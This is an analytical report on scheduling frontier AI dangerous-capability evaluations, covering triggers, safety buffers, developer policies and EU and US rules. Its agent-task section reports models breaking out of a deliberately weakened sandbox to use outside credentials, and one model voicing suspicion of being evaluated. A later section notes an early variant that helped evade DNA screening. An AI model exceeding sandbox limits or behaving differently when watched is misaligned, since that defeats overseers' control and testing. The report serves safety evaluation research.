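# How often and at what scale frontier AI developers should run large evaluation campaigns

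## What a large evaluation campaign contains and how it differs from a routine check

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models. They run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test those models for abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Software can run some of these tests in a few days, but others need virologists, professional hackers or groups of volunteers, and take weeks. Because a developer has a limited testing team and many versions of its models, it has to choose which versions to test fully, and when.

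A developer soon has many versions of a model it could evaluate. It saves copies, called checkpoints, throughout training, and the version it finally releases is also a checkpoint. Even a developer that evaluated only its releases would have to do so often. Each release usually comes with a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. Between those dates, the company published at least five other system cards, which works out at a new model, or pair of models, about every five weeks.

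Developers use two kinds of testing. A routine check is a small, mostly automated test that they can easily repeat on many versions of a model. An evaluation campaign is a large, planned set of tests across several risk areas, often with expert testers, human trials or outside evaluators, and it ends in one judgement about the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, provides for both. According to Business Standard, it pairs scalable automated evaluations with deeper assessments by experts and external researchers.

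The judgement at the end of a campaign usually concerns a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the company's CB-1 threshold as the point at which a model can give real help to a person with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, when it can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

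Sensible developers leave a safety buffer between the test score at which they act and the score they judge dangerous, so that the next model does not reach the dangerous level untested. For instance, if experts thought a model became dangerous at 80% on some laboratory test, a developer might act at 60%. A buffer also protects against unexpected gains in the capabilities of a model already on sale, because users often find better ways to prompt and equip a model in the months after its release.

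### The parts of a campaign

That last point comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The Forum is an industry body and was describing its own members' practices in April 2025, so its account is neither independent nor recent, but the kinds of test it lists are still the ones in the cards of late 2026. The paper groups them by purpose. A relative assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already tested. A bottleneck assessment checks for a specific skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as competence at a laboratory bench. A threat simulation acts out a large part of an attack from start to finish.

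Automated question sets take the least effort of any part of a campaign. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, ran five of them on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model's score on a virology test as about 61%, roughly three points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and well above the expert baseline of 21.6%. The Forum says developers can finish a relative assessment, which consists mostly of such sets, within days. The sets are also easy to repeat. When OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for life-science work, it already had several biology sets available, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has a heading for each.

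Question sets test knowledge, but building a working weapon takes more than knowledge. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. In the virology test, for example, a model nearly tripled the experts' score, the most obvious yardstick, but that result does not show whether a novice using the model could grow a virus.

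Agent tasks come closer to real work. The tester gives the model tools and a goal and lets it act over many steps, for example to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark covers 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, of which Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Once somebody has built the environment, running it again costs little labour. Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and could quote figures for five models side by side: Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. (The comparison needs some caution, since Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often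 than earlier Claude models did.)

Much of the slow work in this part is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Evaluators might give the model a debugger and let it try the same break-in ten times, train it further on the task, or undo the training that makes it refuse. Without this work, a test can underestimate what a determined attacker could get the model to do. The Forum estimates that a bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings look worrying.

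In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model as an attacker might. The AI Security Institute used two versions, one with fixed steps from a criminal scenario and one with only a broad goal, such as making a lot of money. Experts notice things that a fixed list of questions cannot reveal, but they cover less ground. The Institute usually tested each scenario only once, so one lucky or unlucky session can strongly affect the result. It allowed one to two weeks for testing with some expert involvement and several weeks for full expert red-teaming. Experts must repeat this work for each new model.

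Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 produced two numbers that a question set would not have. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results of the exercise, which had two scenarios with 16 participants each and tasks of 16 hours. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Both numbers are opinions, though, and the graders did not watch anyone do the work that they estimated would take 15 days.

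An uplift trial replaces that estimate with a measurement by comparing people who do a task with a model's help to people who do it without. In the Forum's example, biology novices attempt technical steps relevant to pathogen engineering, some with an AI model and some with only ordinary online resources. This is the most direct evidence a campaign can produce, and the hardest to get. The organisers need enough participants, random assignment and harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. If the trial finds no effect, the sample may just have been too small. A well-equipped laboratory also removes obstacles that real attackers would face.

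The Forum calls such trials extremely resource intensive and doubts that they are feasible, or even informative, for every model. It suggests running them periodically to gauge the general level of risk and then applying the results to representative models. The AI Security Institute had a related use for them, which was to establish what level of ability is worrying so that cheap automated tests can then check for it. A good trial therefore remains useful after the model it tested is obsolete, as long as scores on the automated tests still correspond to the ability measured in the trial.

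Outside evaluation adds people who do not work for the developer. They bring their own tests and their own ideas of what could go wrong. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. With OpenAI's software filters switched off, an early variant had refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders, where earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused every request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. (Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.)

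Eighteen days is generous for this field. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that SecureBio agreed to five business days for the earlier GPT-6 Astra and received four, although under a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, 20 business days or more are often necessary. An evaluator with ready-made tests can repeat them quickly, so access is the scarce resource. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which it announced in September 2026, tries a different approach by using embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff over a long period.

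In the written judgement, the developer uses all this to reach a decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, that it remains far from substituting for Anthropic's own researchers, and that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour is low. Such documents can be very long, and one card runs to 319 pages according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents the company's case on misalignment as eight numbered claims with an argument for each, which at least lets readers see where they disagree.

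Thezvi complains that the developer gathers a lot of data for these judgements and then decides by intuition. He thinks the resulting decisions are mostly good, but he wants to know what score would have crossed the next threshold. This is a fair question, because without an answer a bigger campaign produces more evidence but no clearer verdict. Some developers write down their methods and scoring rules before they begin. The Forum's reason for not always doing so is that the flaws in a new experiment often appear only when somebody runs it.

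### The campaign for GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026 in two versions, Astra and the lighter Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers three areas of dangerous capability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), as well as safeguards and OpenAI's own use of the models. Within biology, OpenAI separates the tests for its "High" threshold from those for the stricter "Critical" one, and labels a third group informational. The counts below come from SecureBio, Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

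| Area | Test | Counts and results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Bio-Probe: predict which hypotheses an experiment will support | 21 unpublished results from seven academics | Turner |
| Biology | EUREKA-Bench: invent prediction methods in computational biology | Tasks in five fields, from enzyme function to gene regulation | Turner |
| Biology | Simulated laboratory work, by Sequitur Research | Three harmless organisms | Turner |
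| Biology | Outside evaluation by SecureBio | Five question sets, two agent tasks, one refusal test, manual probing by virologists | SecureBio |
| Cybersecurity | Attacks on flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, disclosed June to August 2026 | Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, Sol in 50.5%, GPT-6 Astra in 31.5% | Infobae |
| Cybersecurity | Outside evaluation by Irregular | New flaws in widely used systems; 15 hardest challenges unsolved | Infobae |

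In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's verdict that both versions reach Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and that only Astra reaches High in AI self-improvement. The tests behind a verdict like this provide evidence of very different strength. Bio-Probe has only twenty-one experimental results, so luck can noticeably move the score, and OpenAI itself calls the test exploratory. The jump from 31.5% to 53.5% on browser attacks is much harder to dismiss.

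### Frequency, scale and sequence

People who say that developers should "test more" may mean any of three things. Frequency is how often a campaign happens, scale is how many risk areas, tasks, repeated runs and testers it includes, and sequence is which result leads to which next test. A developer can raise one and lower another. SecureBio had only five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra and the date was fixed, so it reduced the scope of its assessment.

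Developers also need a unit for frequency, which could be campaigns per release, per year, or per step of progress. A common measure of progress is effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training run uses the same computation as the last one, but with an algorithm that gets twice as much out of it, effective compute doubles while raw computation stays the same. The Forum mentions simple computation cut-offs below which developers skip assessment, with exceptions for specialised models such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

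The AI Security Institute sketched a sequence that began with automated tests. A concerning or surprising result led to one or two weeks of partly manual work, and a large jump in capability led to several weeks of full red-teaming and possibly an uplift trial. A trigger is a condition that a developer sets in advance and that obliges it to start a large campaign. The sequence saves a great deal of work if the automated tests are reliable. If they miss a real danger, the more thorough testing never starts, and the Institute listed this problem as an open question.

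The order in which a developer assesses its models also matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on the fact that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 argues similarly that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier. Anthropic still tested both models, but one large campaign can provide some of the evidence needed for several later models, so the right number of campaigns may be well below the number of releases.

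There are four main views on what should determine how often and at what scale developers run large campaigns. The first is that a developer should run one whenever a model is sufficiently more capable than the last model that went through one. The second is that campaigns should follow releases and set dates, because outsiders can check a date more easily than a claim about progress. The third is that testing should run throughout training and internal use, since some models could do harm before they reach customers. The fourth is that once a developer accepts that its models are dangerous without safeguards, it should shift effort from measuring the danger to testing whether the safeguards withstand attack.

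## The view that capability growth should trigger large campaigns

People who want capability growth to trigger large campaigns argue that a model becomes dangerous when it gains an ability that earlier models lacked, not when six months have passed or a company begins to sell it. They also argue that a campaign is worth running only if the result could change what the developer does. If a new model is barely better than one that virologists and hackers examined last month, another month of their work will probably lead to the same conclusion.

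This could save work for a developer that releases models as often as Anthropic does, about every five weeks. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year (a rate explained below), it grows only about 1.3-fold between releases on average. A developer that ran a campaign at every fourfold increase would run one for about every five releases and rely on routine checks in between.

The same rule can also bring a campaign forward. If a better training method suddenly makes a model far more capable than its predecessor, the developer must test it at once, whereas a developer on a fixed schedule might wait months. The rule also covers models that a company uses internally and never sells.

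### Anthropic's two-stage rule

Anthropic had the most explicit rule of this kind, in versions 2.0 to 2.2 of its policy on severe risks. Version 2.2, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect in May 2025 and used the same wording as version 2.1 from that March.

Anthropic began with a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if its results on automated tests in risky fields had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation gains had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment in other cases. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

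Anthropic defined effective compute by a model's performance. A fourfold rise meant that a new pretrained model performed as well on the relevant tasks as the older model would have if trained with four times the computation. (Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science. A better algorithm would therefore count towards the fourfold rise if it improved the pretrained model, and no one would have to estimate its value separately.

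In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to argue that it had identified the most likely routes to catastrophe and that its tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Its researchers had to try to elicit those skills using the resources a realistic attacker would have. They also had to make an informal forecast of how much the results would improve before the next round. Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment, including the decision, within about a month of the trigger.

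If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a capability threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. This default was sensible because an inconclusive campaign led to stronger safeguards. Anthropic replaced the whole scheme with version 3 of its policy in February 2026.

### What other developers chose

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a smaller initial multiple, promising evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough had occurred, with a monthly report to the company's leaders. The tests were demanding because OpenAI intended to run them on versions of the model fine-tuned for the misuse in question. The framework had no less demanding first stage that could rule out the need for the full tests.

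In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the multiple and split its tests into two kinds. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests with preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the results and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" with experts and outside evaluators. OpenAI said it needed tests that could keep up because advances in reasoning let it build better models with less training and release them more often.

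Anthropic's small checks measured how much a model's capabilities had grown since the last campaign, so the company would keep running campaigns even while its models were nowhere near dangerous. OpenAI's small checks measure how close a model is to a fixed level, which saves effort while that level is far off. However, OpenAI's approach relies more heavily on the automated tests, because if they underrate a model, a deep dive may never start even if the model keeps improving. OpenAI partly addresses this by running periodic deep dives to check those tests.

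Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company later dropped these intervals and came to rely on "early warning" evaluations, with an alert threshold set below the level of dangerous capability.

The evaluation nonprofit METR collected the rules of these and other companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table gives the rules as METR quoted them in December 2025.

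| Developer | Small check | What leads to a larger assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Automated benchmarks, for example at the end of a training run | First external release of a new model; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance |
| Microsoft | "Leading indicator" tests during and after pretraining, before deployment, and at least every six months | Any sign of frontier capabilities |
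| Meta | First tests on an early checkpoint, across the risk areas | Performance good enough to make a threat scenario worth testing |
| Naver, a South Korean internet company | Amount of computing, as an indicator of performance | Every three months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance |
| G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi | Public and in-house benchmarks | Results that cannot rule out a hazardous capability |
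| Magic, a coding start-up | A public coding test, LiveCodeBench | A score above 50%, or performance beyond the current frontier in coding |

G42's rule is unusual in letting the company rely on evaluations of another company's model instead of running its own. If G42's model scores below the other model on the relevant public benchmarks, and evaluators have found the other model to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. This is reasonable for a company behind the frontier, provided that the original evaluators elicited the other model's capabilities properly, but a company at the frontier has no stronger model to compare its own with.

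Magic's 50% mark is limited in a different way because a model can pass it only once. The mark sets the point at which a young company should start taking dangerous capabilities seriously, and passing it requires the company to add a full set of evaluations to its policy. The company then needs another rule for when to run its second and third campaigns.

OpenAI still seems to be using the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework in late 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties and described the framework as the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was coming. But OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version when it rated its model Astra on 1 September, and its November card for GPT-6.2 uses the same "High" and "Critical" levels.

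### From a multiple of compute to months

A developer that has to book virologists needs to know roughly when a fourfold rise in effective compute will come. Effective compute grows through more computation and better algorithms, and the two growth factors multiply. If training computation grows 5x a year and algorithms get 3x more out of it each year, effective compute grows 15x a year. The time to reach any multiple is the logarithm of that multiple divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so a fourfold rise takes ln 4 / ln 15, or 0.51 years, which is about six months.

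Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than computation, so the table holds growth in computation at 5x a year and varies the rate of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Yearly growth in effective compute | Months to a 2x rise | Months to a 4x rise | Months to a 6x rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 7.5x | 4.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 |
| 3x | 15x | 3.1 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 6x | 30x | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |

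If algorithms improve 6x a year instead of 3x, the wait for a fourfold rise in effective compute shortens by only a fifth, from about six months to about five. An error in the estimated growth of training compute has a similar effect. *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, August 2023) put that growth at about 2x a year and said that better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months. At those rates, a fourfold rise takes about ten months. These estimates are old, but they show that the same trigger can mean one campaign a year or more than two, depending on the growth rates assumed.

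A wrong estimate does more harm if the developer uses it to decide whether the trigger has gone off. Suppose a developer multiplies its growth in raw computation by an assumed 3x a year for algorithms, when the real figure is 6x. If it calculates a fourfold rise after six months, the real rise is about 5.7-fold. Anthropic's definition avoids this mistake because it uses measured performance. The developer may still forecast the date wrongly, but the trigger will go off at the right point.

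The same arithmetic shows which condition in a mixed rule would trigger a campaign first. Under Anthropic's rule, the fourfold condition comes before the six-month one only if effective compute grows more than 16x a year. That is close to the 15x in the example, so both conditions mattered. Under Naver's rule, a sixfold rise comes before the three-month date only if growth exceeds about 1,300x a year (6⁴). In practice, Naver has a calendar rule with an exception for extremely fast growth, and Google DeepMind's early aim was similarly weighted toward the calendar.

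### Why the trigger must be smaller than the safety buffer

The worst case for a capability trigger is a model that scores just below the alarm level, because the developer then need not run another campaign until the next trigger. If the safety buffer is fourfold, like the trigger, the model can reach the dangerous level just as the new campaign begins.

A developer's buffer has to cover all the progress that can occur before the next verdict. If a fourfold increase in effective compute triggers a campaign and growth is 15x a year, the frontier advances by another factor of 1.25 during a month-long campaign, for a total of fivefold. If users' gains after release are worth another doubling of effective compute (a figure chosen only for illustration), the buffer has to be tenfold. If the developer has also underestimated algorithmic progress, as in the example above, it needs a buffer of about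 fifteenfold.

Anthropic recognised parts of this problem. It required headroom for advances in widely accessible techniques, because a customer might fine-tune a model in the months after testing, or a thief might steal and improve it. The company admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step until stronger safeguards were ready. This was a good idea, since a thin buffer calls for a smaller step, but the officer did not have to impose the limit.

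The buffer is a gap between test scores, while the trigger is a multiple of compute, so a developer has to convert one into the other. In the earlier example of the laboratory test, the alarm is at 60% and the danger level is 80%. If each doubling of effective compute adds five points, the 20-point gap covers four doublings, or a sixteenfold rise, which is just enough. If each doubling adds ten points, the gap covers only a fourfold rise, which is not enough. The developer would need to know in advance how many points each doubling adds, and to trust that the score will not jump.

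A developer that uses a large buffer has to put strong safeguards on models that may be harmless, and Anthropic expected "a substantial period" in which it could neither show that a model was near a threshold nor rule it out. A smaller trigger allows a smaller buffer. With a twofold step and the same other assumptions, a fivefold buffer is enough instead of a tenfold one, but the developer has to run a campaign every three months instead of every six. I expect more frequent campaigns to be worthwhile where unnecessary safeguards are disruptive, for instance if they block legitimate biologists from using a model.

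### Testing more often as training advances

Developers can also use a multiple of compute to schedule tests within a single training run. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi) quotes OpenAI's 2023 summary of its rule, which promised evaluations "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". If a run uses compute at a steady pace, the last four doublings come an eighth, a quarter and half of the way through, and at the end. The developer would therefore test often at the start, when the model is weak, and not at all between the halfway point and the end.

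Hillebrandt proposed the opposite pattern, in which developers run automatic checks at shorter and shorter intervals as a training run advances, before the model approaches the performance of the last frontier model. He suggested shortening the intervals exponentially after 10^22 operations of training computation. If a check found a sudden jump in performance, or if early results suggested that the model would end up far beyond the frontier, the run would stop automatically.

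Hillebrandt also suggested that developers with a new algorithm or dataset first train a model with far less computation than the frontier model used, for example 10^19 operations, and then pause to test it. Although developers can measure computation precisely, they cannot know in advance how much a new method will help. If the small model is much better than expected, a full-sized run is likely to produce a leap in capability.

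Hillebrandt wanted to check this often because the easiest measure to collect can mislead. Developers already track "loss", the model's error in predicting its training data, which falls early in a run. Useful abilities often appear later, sometimes quite suddenly. Some of that suddenness comes from the tests, because a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer shows no progress until the model gets the answer fully right. Hillebrandt wanted tests of real abilities alongside loss, and research on whether loss can predict those abilities.

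Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of falsely detecting a jump, twenty independent checks have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Hillebrandt proposed a statistical correction, but it would make each check less sensitive to real jumps. His post is a one-page sketch without an experiment, and automatically stopping an expensive run would require better evidence. The pattern itself is easier to defend, since an extra automated check costs little and a model is most likely to do something no earlier model could in the last part of a run.

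### A capability screen followed by safety tests

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes using capability to decide which models should undergo expensive tests. It addresses how regulators should identify the general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" and therefore carry heavier legal duties. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published it as an external study, so it is not the Commission's position.

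In the first tier, every general-purpose model gets a fairly cheap set of capability benchmarks and efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control, such as simulated chats with users. A model that scores below a set threshold and shows no warning signs normally needs no more testing. Models above the threshold go on to a second tier of costlier tests for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, as do weaker models intended for high-risk fields, such as medical diagnosis. A group of experts from several disciplines would set the threshold.

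The exceptions matter because, as Vanschoren argues, high capability is not the same as high risk. A model with modest general scores may still be willing and able to help with a particular kind of attack. A general capability score could therefore be a poor guide to the risk of a specialized model such as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, which is built for the life sciences. Willingness can also change while capability hardly changes. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra agreed to almost every request for help in evading DNA screening, which a rule based only on the model's small gain in virology would have missed.

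The first tier would save the companies that build the strongest models very little, because all their new models would pass the minimum. These companies would still need something like Anthropic's comparison with the last model tested. Vanschoren's scheme is more useful to a regulator sorting hundreds of models of very different strength.

### When capability grows without more pretraining

The main objection to this view is that Anthropic's measure of effective compute tracked pretrained models, so it could miss all the gains made after pretraining. Developers now get large gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. They also give models better tools and let them use more computation on each answer.

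Successful browser attacks rose by 22 percentage points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If a developer achieved a gain of that size in three months through reinforcement learning on an unchanged pretrained model, measured effective compute would not rise, and the six-month condition would not be met either. Under the letter of Anthropic's old rule, only the officer's discretion could then trigger a campaign.

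A further problem is that a model's capability varies with the amount of computation used to run it. An attacker who makes a thousand attempts may succeed where a tester who made ten did not. OpenAI therefore tests at the highest available settings with the best available tools, but still treats the result as a lower bound on what users might achieve.

Defenders of capability triggers can replace effective compute with direct tests of capability. A developer can compare models on tests of hacking or virology, after reinforcement learning and with tools attached. OpenAI's scalable evaluations and Microsoft's leading-indicator tests both work this way. Anthropic called effective compute a fairly new concept that it might replace, and used the six-month condition because it had no measure for gains from fine-tuning and elicitation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models,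 as METR quotes it, lists computation at the time of use and access to tools among the possible trigger points for light tests.

This reply seems right to me as far as it goes.

Using scores from small checks as the trigger keeps the principle that capability growth should prompt large campaigns, but the arithmetic is no longer simple. Nobody can convert a ten-point rise on a hacking test into months, or into a safety buffer, without knowing how fast scores on that test are rising. The developer also depends more heavily on the quality of its small checks.

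OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026 shows the approach working. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had a Critical level of hacking ability. The company then gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that the model had reached that level. The deeper work took 25 days, close to the month that Anthropic had once allowed itself, and it began because of a test result, before the model was on sale. The case is weaker evidence about how often initial tests miss dangerous abilities, because a miss would have left no such record.

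## The view that releases and the calendar should set the dates

OpenAI decided on its own that Astra's first results warranted deeper tests, and outsiders learned of the decision from the company. Supporters of fixed dates want a rule that still works when a developer overlooks a jump in capability or doesn't want to find one. They would require a large campaign before each major launch, or every few months, whatever the small checks show.

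Anyone can see whether a company published a report before a launch or within six months of the last one, but growth in capability is much harder to check from outside. In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to establish how fast Anthropic's models were improving. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR interviewed employees and received internal data over about eleven weeks. METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled in a year, but its researchers disagreed on some points, and Anthropic's redactions limited what it could publish. If an expert evaluator needs that much access, the public has little chance of catching a developer that wrongly decides its new model is not "notably more capable" than the last.

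A date also leaves less room for argument inside the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold for automated AI research at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The company reworded it in April and again in July, when it admitted in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each rewording may well have been an improvement, but a manager who wants to avoid a campaign can dispute a definition like that much more easily than a deadline of 1 March.

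A predictable schedule also helps testers. An uplift trial needs volunteers, laboratory space and virologists, who have other jobs to plan around. If campaigns start every March and September, the organisers can book people months ahead, whereas a capability trigger could require a campaign in any week of the year.

### Launches and intervals

A release rule requires testing before customers can use a model, so the results arrive while the company can still delay the launch. The rule also applies however soon one launch follows another. But it never requires testing of a model that the company doesn't release. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed an unreleased "Model 2" that was more capable than Mythos 5 and that its staff used heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*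 (2026) notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The public learned about Model 2 and its score because a periodic report was due.

A periodic rule makes the developer account for every model it has in use on a given date. It also brings up problems unrelated to a new model. The same August report disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded a verdict from February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The drawback is that a report may come long after a model's release. At one release every five weeks, a six-month period contains about five launches, and customers could use the first model for most of that period before the report appeared.

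Sometimes the important change is in the company as a whole. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not reached the threshold for automated AI research. A day later, in an amended share prospectus, the company declared that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is going. A rule that covers only new releases would not have led the company to assess its overall progress.

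### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice combines both kinds of rule with triggers like those in the previous section. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, while Meta refused.

Under Measure 1.2, the developer runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life at trigger points it chooses. It can define these points by time, training computation, stage of development or user access. It also monitors the model after release and takes account of serious incidents. If any of this looks worrying, the developer has to assess the model more broadly or deeply, up to a full assessment.

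The full assessment has four steps. The developer identifies the severe risks the model might pose, analyses each one (the step that involves the demanding evaluations), and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete the assessment at least once before it places the model on the market, though it can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still holds. A developer with two very similar models therefore doesn't have to run the same human trial twice.

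The developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that this justification has been materially undermined. A new tool that greatly extends what the model can do, a serious incident, or the discovery that a key test was misleading could all undermine it. If the developer is making the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model.

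A developer must also update its report on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools have not changed, if a more capable model will come out within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

A company that releases a better model every five weeks will rarely reach the six-month date, because each launch requires its own assessment and pushes older models out of the top group. The date matters more when a company keeps a model on sale for a long time and keeps adjusting it. Suppose the company adds a search tool in January, a little more training in March and longer reasoning in May. It might judge each change too small to undermine the original justification, but in June it would have to assess all three together.

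Under the Code, the developer still chooses the trigger points for the light tests and decides what counts as a material change. Only the launch and the six-month date are beyond its control, and the six-month date has exceptions.

### Laws in California and New York

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

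The same developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment of internal use every three months, "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that it has given the office in writing. The developer proposes that schedule, so it has considerable flexibility. The law also exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so officials can check whether one arrived on time but journalists and rival experts cannot.

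SB 53 sets dates for reporting but leaves testing to the developer, who must publish a safety framework and then follow it. Anthropic has written a compliance framework for such laws, separate from its voluntary policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, California can hold Anthropic to a schedule for summarizing its internal assessments, but the framework would not require the company to carry out any assessments.

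New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 developers are preparing for it but do not yet have to comply. As amended, the act closely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

| Rule | At a launch | By the calendar | When something changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Full assessment before the model goes on the market | Updated report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | New assessment when the safety justification is materially undermined |
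| California's SB 53 | Published summary of risk assessments | Summary on internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Incident report, usually within 15 days |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Risk Report every three to six months | Analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |

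### Anthropic's change to periodic Risk Reports

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the fourfold trigger with Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months and cover several models together. It also dropped the promise to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptably low regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if careful companies paused while others carried on with weak safeguards.

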